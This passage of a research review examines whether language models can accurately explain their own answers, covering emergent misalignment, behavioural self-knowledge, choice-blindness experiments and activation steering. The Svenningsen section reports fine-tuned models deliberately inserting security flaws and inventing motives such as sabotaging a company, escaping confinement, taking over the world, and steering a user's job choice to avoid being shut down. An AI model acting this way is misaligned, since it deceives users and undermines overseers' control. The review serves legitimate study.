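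A lack of introspection does not explain all of this. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needed only 16 labelled strings to work out even the most complex rule. GPT-3 had enough information in the prompt to find the rule as an outsider would, but it failed to do that too. Fine-tuning may not have greatly reduced its ability to state the rule, either. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time on the three types it classified best.

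GPT-4, also without fine-tuning, managed 72% on its own best three types. Some of this large improvement may come from GPT-4's training to follow instructions, which the original GPT-3 lacked. The result shows that a better model can state a rule it is following, but not how the model knows the rule, since GPT-4 could have inferred it from the examples. Ryd's rules question avoids this problem by hiding the model's earlier answers, but this also removes the evidence that would let a capable model infer the rule. The two studies therefore found similar failures on rather different tests.

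### Harmful answers that few people ask about

People especially want to know why a model gave an answer when the answer is alarming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code.

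Published exchanges in which a model trained on answers alone is asked for its reasons seem to be scarce, so there is little direct evidence of how these models justify what they say. Studies in this area mostly grade the answers and count how many are harmful. Graham and colleagues came closer when they asked a fine-tuned model whether it had goals its developers had not intended, but that is different from asking it to explain a particular answer.

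The gap is noticeable in Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, where asking the model for its reasons would have been a natural step. Woodruff noticed in 2025 that models with this kind of broad misalignment tend to have unpopular tastes in art, music and atmosphere. Woodruff then tried the reverse, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on conversations in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant gives an unpopular answer. None of the examples was harmful, but the resulting model gave misaligned answers an average of 15.9% of the time on the questions that Betley, Tan and colleagues had used.

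A matching set of popular preferences had a notably smaller effect, so it seems to matter that the tastes are unpopular, not just that the assistant expresses them. Woodruff found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. In some versions of the training data, the assistant gave longer answers that explained its preference. The unpopular tastes still led to misalignment even when the answers were mildly worded and included a good deal of explanation. A liking for low ceilings would fit easily into a dataset like this, although the lettings examples only name a flat and never express a liking for anything.

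Commenters disagreed about what the model had learned. Some suggested that it might have taken on the character of someone who enjoys provoking people, or of someone cartoonishly evil. Others thought that a model may not keep standards of taste separate from moral standards, or wondered whether it had learned to give unpopular answers on every subject. Woodruff did not report asking the models why they liked what they liked, which would take little extra work. A provocateur might explain a favourite song by how much it annoys people, while someone with eccentric taste would be more likely to talk about the song. The reply could be a confabulation, so it could only suggest what to investigate next.

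### A reason with nothing in it

One study recorded models' reasons for harmful behaviour, although the models wrote them before acting and without being asked. In *Inducing Unprompted Misalignment in LLMs*, Svenningsen (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 on 10 to 20 coding examples, along with many simple sums to get the data past OpenAI's content filter. In up to half of the coding examples, the assistant deliberately put a security flaw in the code.

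In those examples, the user's message began, "You notice there is a reason to help write bad or malicious code." The assistant then wrote in a scratchpad, a space for reasoning before the answer, that it had noticed a reason to insert a flaw "consistent with my goals". The examples never specified the reason or the goals.

Svenningsen then gave the models new coding requests that didn't mention a reason. A typical prompt told the model that it was GPT-4, owned by OpenAI, and that it was helping someone at Alphabet. The models now supplied their own reasons. While helping programmers at a competitor, a model that had been told it was Google's Gemini wrote that its objective was to sabotage OpenAI. Another wrote, "My primary goal is to get out of the box." A third wrote that it planned to take over the world, starting with code that exposed personal information.

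Some of the reasons made no sense. One model wrote that it had "detected a Kolmogorov complexity bomb" and would prioritize avoiding harm from the bomb while editing the code. No such bomb exists, although Kolmogorov complexity is a real concept, defined as the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data.

The invented motives also appeared outside coding. When a user mentioned possibly taking a job at another AI company, the model set out in one scratchpad to talk the user out of it, because the move might lead to the model being turned off. In another, it tried to work out which employer would lead to the model being used more. Svenningsen estimates that such behaviour occurred in 10–20% of the non-coding replies but did not measure it carefully.

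The word "unprompted" in the title overstates the result, because the training examples taught the models to insert flaws and to mention goals of their own. The models had to invent only the content of those goals. In the worst case, a model combined a security flaw with deceptive reasoning, or left a flaw out to build trust, in 48.33% of its coding replies. That model's prompt at test time also included examples of good and bad behaviour. GPT-4 graded the replies, and a limit of three fine-tuning runs a day kept the number of models small.

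Even so, the study shows how readily a model can give a motive when its training hasn't supplied one. Although the habit of inserting flaws came from the same few examples, the motives varied widely between replies. If one hidden goal had been producing the flaws, it should have appeared more consistently in the replies. It seems more likely that the models had learned to write a flaw and a reason together, and took the reason from whatever they had read about dangerous AI.

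The motives may still have influenced the code, since they came before it. The models inserted flaws more often when the programmer worked for a competitor, which is consistent with a wish to harm competitors. But the prompt included the company names, which could have affected the motive and the code separately. Some models also favoured their owners without this training. Several versions of Claude refused about 40% of requests to help someone at a competing company.

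Svenningsen considers the objection that a scratchpad hinting at hidden reasons encourages the model to play a villain. The reply is that the models also wrote working security flaws of kinds that were not in the training examples, although the study did not count how often. This reasonably supports the claim that the harmful behaviour was real. It doesn't support the claim that the stated motives were real, because a model can write a working security flaw and still make up the reason for it.

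## Fine-tuned models that describe their new tendencies correctly

Ryd's models learned to play a game but then stated its rules incorrectly. Other models trained only on answers have correctly described what they learned, sometimes using numbers. In most of these studies, researchers asked about a general tendency, such as risk-taking. *Behavioural self-knowledge*, which many papers call behavioural self-awareness, is the ability to describe such a tendency without seeing examples of it in the conversation.

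### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices such as one between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller, guaranteed reward. The training answer was always the riskier option, but nothing in the examples described this pattern. In a new conversation, the researchers asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the reply as "Risk-seeking". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could also state, "The code I write is insecure."

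A third group of models learned to play Make Me Say. In this game, the model tries to get its partner to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing that there is a game.

Bozoukov and colleagues reran all three experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, to find out how little training is enough. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights alone. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes a layer's output like this:

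output = Wx + α(a · x)b

Here x is the layer's input, W holds its original weights and α is a constant. Training sets only a and b. The adapter computes a single number, a · x, and adds the fixed direction b in proportion to it, so only the amount varies. A steering vector is simpler because it adds the same amount every time.

The table shows the share of replies that Bozoukov and colleagues classed as self-aware.

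| Trained tendency | Larger adapters in all layers | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | One trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting a partner to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting a partner to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

A single direction in a single layer did nearly as well as training throughout the model, although the rank-1 figures are for the best layer in each case. Each direction worked only for its own subject. When the researchers added a risk vector and asked about code, 18–22% of replies counted as self-aware, and when they added a code vector and asked about risk, 10–11% did. The study gives no scores for the original models, so these figures are the closest available substitute for a baseline.

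Some of the questions are easy. A random guess between "risk" and "safety" would be right half the time. Another question tells the model that the user has just said "Ring" and asks how the model feels.

Self-description also doesn't always work. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes it as severely limited for behaviours that appear only after a narrow trigger, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls it unreliable in models that haven't been trained to do it.

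### A hundred characters with random preferences

A model might call itself risk-seeking after learning little more than an association with the word "risk". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for numbers that are much harder to guess. They invented 100 shoppers, each choosing between products of one kind. Macbeth was buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. The products differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute.

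Each shopper has a weight for each of five attributes. A product's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the product's position in that attribute's range, from 0 to 1. The shopper picks the product with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 30 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these attributes. Condo A has high ceilings and a large floor area, at 0.9 and 0.8 of the two ranges, so these attributes add −72 + 24 = −48 to its score. Condo B is at 0.2 and 0.3, so they add −16 + 9 = −7 to its score, and Macbeth picks Condo B. Like the lettings model, GPT-4o could therefore learn to prefer low ceilings.

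The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the products and the choice, but never the weights.

They then had the models make 50 new choices for each shopper and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. This method treats the log odds of choosing product A as a weighted sum of the five differences between the products and finds the weights that best fit the choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini.

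Finally, in fresh conversations, the researchers showed the models two products and asked them to state how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without giving their choice. The researchers did this with ten pairs of products for each shopper and averaged the replies. In two further experiments, they trained the models to give better reports and tested them on preferences that did not come from fine-tuning.

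| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, compared with the fine-tuned model's choices | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| After explanation training, for other shoppers | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences the model already had, before explanation training | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences the model already had, after explanation training | .71 | .70 |

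The first two rows are the most important. The original models had the same common sense and saw the same questions, but their reports were almost unrelated to the new preferences, so the fine-tuned models must have learned something from the choices that they could later express in numbers.

In the explanation training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The weights were random, so seeing Macbeth's could not help a model work out Thor's. The models must therefore have become better at reporting what they had already learned from Thor's choices.

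Part of the improvement could come from learning how to use the scale. A model may give price a weight of 80 to indicate that price matters a lot, when the correct weight for a bargain hunter is −80. Examples of correct reports would correct this mistake without giving the model better access to its preferences.

The last experiment used 100 new shoppers, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models hadn't been trained on these shoppers and chose according to their own ideas of what each would like. Explanation training also improved the models' reports of the weights behind these choices, so it did more than help them recite preferences from fine-tuning. However, common sense can shape both a choice and the report about it. Another model with similar common sense might have guessed the weights just as well, but the experiment didn't test this.

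### What a correlation of .5 means for one report

A correlation of .5 means that the reports account for a quarter of the variation in the actual weights, since .5² = .25. For someone reading a single report, it may be more useful to know how often it gets the direction right, such as whether Macbeth likes high or low ceilings. If the reported and actual weights both followed bell curves centred on zero, the chance would be:

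1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = .5, the level before explanation training, a report would get the direction right about two times in three, compared with one in two for a coin toss. At r = .75, the level after training, it would be right about 77% of the time. These figures are rough because the researchers drew the weights evenly from the whole range.

The study averaged ten replies, so a single reply would probably be less accurate. But 50 choices give only an approximate estimate of the weights a model is using, and errors in that estimate make the reports look less accurate than they are. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would have a perfect correlation.

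People also report such weights imperfectly. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for human reports is about .80. With a correlation of .5, a model's reports could help an auditor find patterns across hundreds of preferences, but they give little reason to trust the model's explanation of a single decision.

### Accurate reports that arrive late

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to make the right choices, with correlations of around .9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to be reversed, which the researchers could not explain.

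One version of the largest model learned to choose well before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices correlated with the intended weights at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only .25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83. A researcher who stopped at step 1,000 would have concluded that the model could learn preferences but not describe them.

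The researchers picked this version's training settings from 15 candidates partly because those settings led to accurate reports, so .83 is an achievable result but not necessarily a typical one. In a similar search with Google's Gemma 4 31B, some runs that chose well also reported well, while the others reported badly throughout.

Accuracy also depended on which layers were trained. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, it could not report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers never had this effect. The researchers suggest that a model already has a mechanism for putting preferences into words, but that it can use only what is stored in early enough layers.

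### Self-knowledge or a learned label

A model can describe its preference accurately even if the preference didn't cause the description. Training on risky choices might make a model take risks and, separately, teach it to call itself a risk-taker. Betley, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the choices and reports could be "two different effects of the same training data".

In the 2025 blog post *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett explain that a model that had learned to label itself risk-seeking would keep using that label even if it stopped preferring risky options. They expect such labels to be less reliable in unfamiliar situations, because training can't supply a label for every situation.

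The steering vectors do not settle whether this kind of self-knowledge is introspective, because a risk vector could produce the risky choice and the word "risk" separately. Morris and Plunkett raise the same objection to experiments in which a model reports thinking about bread after researchers inject that concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes the steering vectors as a sign that this kind of self-knowledge is at least partly introspective.

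Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the shopping study "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They add that the study's models may still have been retrieving a stored fact about their preferences, a possibility Plunkett and colleagues also accept.

One way to look for a label is to train a tendency into a model and then train it out again. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Training on 800 wrong trivia answers made the models harmful in general, with an average score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. Training on the correct answers then lowered the harm score to 0.43, but the self-rating fell much further, to 0.14. This gap came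 mainly from the two smaller models, because the largest had mostly recovered.

One would expect this if the self-description and the behaviour can change separately. However, the harm score counted only the worst of ten replies to each question. A model that is usually harmless but occasionally gives a terrible reply would get a high harm score, even though a low self-rating would fairly describe its usual behaviour.

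Atkinson and colleagues looked inside their models for a shared cause of the choices and the reports. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new shopper. In each pair, one adapter was added to the step-1,000 model and the other to the step-3,000 model, so both chose well but only the second reported well. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the others, where 1 means identical.

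They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the models on the other task. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that, in these models, choices and reports use some of the same learned information. But the similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's reports use the same information as its choices.

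A model's choices and its reports about them might both rely on a stored fact. The model could choose for Macbeth by retrieving something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", and use the same fact when asked about Macbeth's preferences. Its report would then be faithful, even though the model never observed itself choosing. Most users would probably be satisfied with such a report, but Singh and colleagues would not count it as introspection in their strong sense, which requires a model to represent its own internal states.

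### Why these models succeed where others failed

Several differences could explain why these models described themselves accurately and Ryd's did not. Size and length of training are the best tested. Ryd's models had about 8 and 20 billion parameters, and in the Qwen experiments a 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences after ordinary training. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Bozoukov and colleagues got perfect scores on risk from a 9-billion-parameter model. It seems that a small model can report a simple tendency, but that reporting five random weights for each of 100 shoppers requires a larger one.

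Another possible difference is that a taste for risk is a tendency, whereas the rules of a game or a lookup task describe a procedure. No study seems to have trained the same model on both to compare them directly. Some evidence suggests that models can describe procedures. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of hidden functions with meaningless names, and the model could then answer questions about the functions in code and in ordinary language.

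Wang and colleagues tried this with Gemma 3 12B and the function 3x + 2. The model could describe the function when they trained an adapter in a single early layer, but almost never when they trained adapters in all layers. This resembles the Qwen result and suggests that a model may sometimes fail to state a rule because of where training stored it. Ryd's game is worth repeating with training restricted to early layers.

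Familiarity may also matter if, as Wang and colleagues suggest, training works by pushing a model towards a concept it already has. The shopping experiments count against a strict version of this idea, because the larger models could report random preferences that hardly anyone has, such as for a noisy vacuum cleaner with a short hose.

Those models only had to supply numbers, because the question named the five attributes, whereas Ryd's models also had to put the rule into words. None of these studies varied how familiar a concept was while keeping the form of the question the same, so the effect of familiarity remains a guess.

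For users, the most important distinction is between describing how a model generally behaves and explaining one answer. General descriptions are not always accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, across nine sets of tests. The correlation between the models' predictions of their own behaviour and what they did was only .04. For predictions about AI agents in general, it was slightly higher, at .16. These models had not been specially trained in the behaviours, so their tendencies may have been less consistent than that of a model trained on examples that always choose the risky option.

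In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) compared a model's general report with its predictions about single cases. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. After training, the model left out all five for about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

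Part of this failure comes from the training method, which made the model less likely to write the ingredients' names at all. When asked what a professional chef would use, it named at least one of the five for 36% of dishes, down from 93%. When the model listed the ingredients it would use in a particular dish, it was right 87.8% of the time about whether its recipe would leave out each of the five. Agarwal concludes that the model had lost only the ability to list its rules on request.

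That conclusion is doubtful. In the recipes behind the 87.8%, the model left out garlic in only 19% of dishes, which can't be true of a model that leaves out all five ingredients about 90% of the time. The 87.8% may describe a model that was not following the rule at all. Even without this problem, predicting that a recipe will contain no garlic is different from explaining why it contains none. The shopping experiments don't test whether a model can explain a particular choice either, because they compare reported weights with a pattern across many choices. A model could know that it generally prefers low ceilings and still give the wrong reason for choosing Flat B.

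## Experiments that change the answer without training

To find out why the lettings model chose Flat B, a researcher needs to know what caused that particular choice. Knowing how the model was trained isn't enough, because a model that generally prefers low ceilings might still pick one flat for its rent. The researcher can instead cause the answer directly, either by presenting a choice the model never made as its own or by altering the model's activations until its answer changes. The weights stay the same, and the researcher knows where the answer came from, so a false reason is much easier to recognize.

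Psychologists were doing this to people long before language models existed, and their results suggest what to expect.

### Stockings and swapped faces

In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences they thought they saw between the pairs, and none mentioned position.

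This result shows that position influenced the group, but not which people it influenced. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues found a way to identify individuals who gave false reasons. They asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces, and then asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. When people missed a swap, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Someone who praises a smile that only the rejected face has can't have made their choice because of that smile.

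Wu tried the same trick with text. Fifty people, recruited through the research site Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of AI-written replies and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. They did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

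Missing a swap did not always lead to a false reason. Wu also sorted the justifications by which reply they seemed to describe.

| What the justification drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The participant said the reply was the wrong one | 9% |
| The reply the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply shown in its place | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |

Only the 21% are clear cases of confabulation. In one, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a reply that traced the name to the planet Venus, and then saw the other reply, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this other reply as accurate for saying that Lucifer is "the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun". In contrast, the people in the second row may have been giving their real reasons while looking at the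 wrong text.

Some participants who were counted as having missed the swaps may have noticed them. Nine who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out late, or noticed at the time but seen no point in complaining about a website's mistake.

### Telling a model that it chose the other reply

Wu then gave 200 such comparisons to fifteen language models. After each model picked a reply and justified its choice, Wu told it that it had picked the other one, in words such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their real choice was still in the conversation.

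Nine of the models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

In another version, the models first gave only the letter of their choice, with no justification. Four of the fifteen accepted false attributions significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted them less often, and six almost never accepted them in either version. Wu concludes that some models catch the mistake by comparing the user's claim with their own earlier wording, a shallower process than monitoring themselves.

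The experiment may not be able to show this. The letter of the choice was in the conversation both times, so DeepSeek-R1 had all the information it needed to correct the user, but it may have gone along with the user instead. Wu found plenty of evidence that models do this. In a third version, the user credited the model with the right choice but called the other reply "much better" and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate among the thirteen models with usable data was 91.4%. A model that has just written a paragraph in favour of Response B may be less likely to agree that it preferred Response A.

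A model that accepts the false choice, for whatever reason, then has to explain it. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 accepted and explained a false choice once in 100 trials. It had first chosen Response B because it "attempts to refocus the conversation on practical steps", and had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the user credited it with choosing A, it wrote that A "directly addresses the user's request for specific information" and that B introduced "an unnecessary and confusing tangent".

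The whole conversation shows that the model reversed its argument, but someone who saw only the second explanation would have no reason to doubt it. The second reply also began with "Choice: A", so DeepSeek-V3 may have treated the message as a request to compare the two replies again. Even if it did, its explanation could not be a true account of the first choice.

Wu also reports that models accepted the swap more readily when their preference was weak. However, Wu counted a preference as weak if the model had picked the reply that human annotators rejected. A model can disagree with people and still be sure of its choice, so this is only a rough measure of confidence. The probability the model gave to each letter would be a better one.

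### Defending an answer that looks like its own

In a typical conversation, a user asks about an answer the model actually gave, and seeing that answer can change how the model judges the question. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. They then let the model answer again, sometimes after advice from a fictional second model. In half of the conditions, they hid the first answer by replacing it with "xx".

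Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it. Preferring an option because one has already chosen it is called *choice-supportive bias*, and people have it too.

Kumaran and colleagues gave the model an easier task, saying which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model switched away from the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it must still have been using the question and not just copying the first answer.

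When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model, Gemma changed that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, not a significant difference. The bias therefore seems to come from Gemma treating the answer as its own.

Gemma was also oversensitive to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. This fits with Wu's results, in which models that corrected a false attribution gave in when the user pushed for the other choice.

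When a user asks a neutral "why?", the model can still see its answer, the question presents that answer as the model's own, and nothing contradicts it. Gemma held on to its answer most firmly under these conditions, so a model asked "why?" would probably defend its answer, whatever produced it. This is an inference, because Kumaran and colleagues recorded choices and confidence but did not ask for reasons.

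*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports, from tests on 19 models, that models can favour their earlier choices when judging options. In *Kernels of selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote either a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin, and its stated attitude to him then moved towards the essay's view. The shift was much larger when the researchers had given it the illusion of choosing which essay to write.

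### Steering a model into a wrong answer

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, so it changes the processing that leads to the answer, whereas swapping a choice changes only the text. Cox and colleagues used steering to make five small assistant models give wrong answers, then examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering.

They first needed a direction that stood for the answer. They gave the models yes-or-no questions and stopped at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. At that point they recorded the activations in one layer, and later they sorted these by the answer the model went on to give. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

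w = (average activations before "yes") − (average activations before "no")

If the activations for a new question point along w, the model will probably answer "yes", so the researchers could predict most answers before the model wrote any reasoning.

To steer the model, they added a multiple of w to the activations x at every token it wrote:

steered activations = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Steering was applied only on questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so every answer that flipped became wrong.

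Steering a model far enough in any direction can break its reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions will flip about half of its answers. Cox and colleagues therefore compared steering along w with steering along random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. Steering along w always flipped more answers. The difference was especially clear in the two larger models, where random steering flipped fewer answers.

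The model that called Lionel Messi a basketball player was steered with α set to 8. Without steering, it had stated a true premise and answered correctly. If Messi were a basketball player, the steered answer would be correct.

GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind the flipped answers. The researchers then picked 200 graded examples at random to check whether it would grade them the same way again. The first grades give an idea of how common each kind of failure was.

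| Kind of reasoning | Share of the 200 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 23.5% | Told that Mel finished above Ada, the model says this means Ada finished above Mel, so Ada came first |
| Non-entailment | 20% | The model says that limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects the statement that they are the cheapest |
| False premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow | 54% | The model gives a garbled argument containing the word "choyevness", then calls an action appropriate |
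| Sound | 2.5% | Probably grading errors, since every answer was wrong |

Cox and colleagues call the third kind *hallucination*, and it corresponds roughly to what this report calls an incoherent explanation. The boundaries between the kinds are unclear. For example, the reasoning about limes contradicts its own conclusion, so it is both incoherent and a non-entailment. When GPT-5-mini graded the examples a second time, it gave the same grade for 81.5% of them.

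As the steering became stronger, a growing proportion of the reasoning was incoherent and more replies contained no readable answer, a trend that the overall shares don't show. The researchers printed six randomly chosen examples in full. Both confabulations came from the weakest setting (α = 2), and the garbled argument came from α = 12. Six examples from different models prove little, but they fit the trend. A model can still argue for its wrong answer under weak steering, but strong steering damages its ability to make any argument.

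What caused the answers is less clear. Steering continued while the model wrote both its reasoning and its answer, so it could have affected each separately. In the non-entailment cases, the reasoning did not support the answer, which suggests that steering can change the answer directly. In the Messi example, however, steering may have led the model to write the false premise, which may then have helped produce the answer. If so, the stated reason was false about Messi but was still part of the cause.

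In another test, without any steering, Cox and colleagues showed that written reasoning can have this kind of influence. When they replaced the reasoning before correct answers with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually reach the answer without the reasoning. But when they replaced it with subtly wrong reasoning, between 52% and 78% of answers changed on a task about spotting anachronisms.

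The same method hardly worked on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason before answering. Steering along w flipped its answers only slightly more often than steering in random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning.

### Making an accident look intended

Steering can also affect whether a model treats an answer as its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic prefilled Claude's response with a word it had not chosen, such as "bread". Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own when Lindsey injected the matching concept into its activations for the preceding sentence.

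The way Lindsey made the vectors helps explain this. For bread, Lindsey asked Claude to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. Because Claude was about to talk about bread at that moment, injecting the vector may have left something like a plan to say the word.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept reduced Claude's denials more than injecting an unrelated one did, so the effect does not come from the disturbance alone. Claude could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not overwritten the text.

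Claude made up a plausible explanation for one of these words and gave it confidently. The explanation it made up for "bread" was so strange that Claude backed away from it. Both words had the same sort of cause, so the difference in confidence reflected how plausible each explanation sounded. A user who took confidence as a sign that the model knew its reasons would have been misled.

It would be unfair to expect Claude to name the true cause, because nobody had told it about the injection. But it could have faithfully reported the little it could detect by saying that it had meant to say the word and didn't know why.

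### Noticing an injection but getting it wrong

Lindsey also told Claude that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success if Claude reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and the released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. In some failed trials, the injected concept still affected what Claude wrote. After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

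To succeed in this test, a model must both notice an injection and identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured these abilities separately in two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts at many layers. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the best layer for noticing, but named the right concept in only 13.9% at the best layer for identifying.

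Of the 4,733 Qwen replies that named a wrong concept, 3,542 named "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. A model that could partly read the concept should make related mistakes, such as guessing "river" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the injection at the end of the question, before Qwen replied. Qwen still reported an injection about as often, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while the right concept appeared after about 43 words for injections at one layer. Qwen seems to have first detected something unusual and then guessed, and continued injection seems to have sometimes moved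 the guess towards the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results count somewhat against this comparison, since the injected concept could often be read from a model's late layers after the injection had ended. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the information may remain in the activations without being available to whatever process detects the injection.

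Sceptics doubt that even noticing an injection is introspection, because the injection might just make a model more inclined to say "yes". Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions with an obvious negative answer, but Lederman and Mahowald tried questions that were closer to the original. At one setting, Qwen said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it detected that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than either of these at that setting, so a general tendency to agree doesn't fully explain its reports. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

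Another objection is that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to talk about it, and that saying "yes, I detect a thought" is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey tested this by letting Claude talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Claude could then mention the injected concept without claiming to detect it, but it still correctly reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials. This is fairly good evidence against the objection, at least for Claude.

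The prefill experiment has a simpler explanation too. To predict what people write online, a model has to detect when a word doesn't fit and predict that an apology for the mistake may follow. Injecting the concept of bread could make the word "bread" seem less out of place, and so make an apology less likely. The model would be using its earlier predictions about the text, but it wouldn't need to represent them as its own. To test this, researchers could put the odd word in another speaker's turn and ask Claude whether that speaker had meant it. If the injection made Claude as likely to say yes as when the word was in its own turn, the effect would have little to do with self-knowledge.

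For someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because both sides can agree that the model used information from its earlier activations and that its later explanation for the word was made up.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

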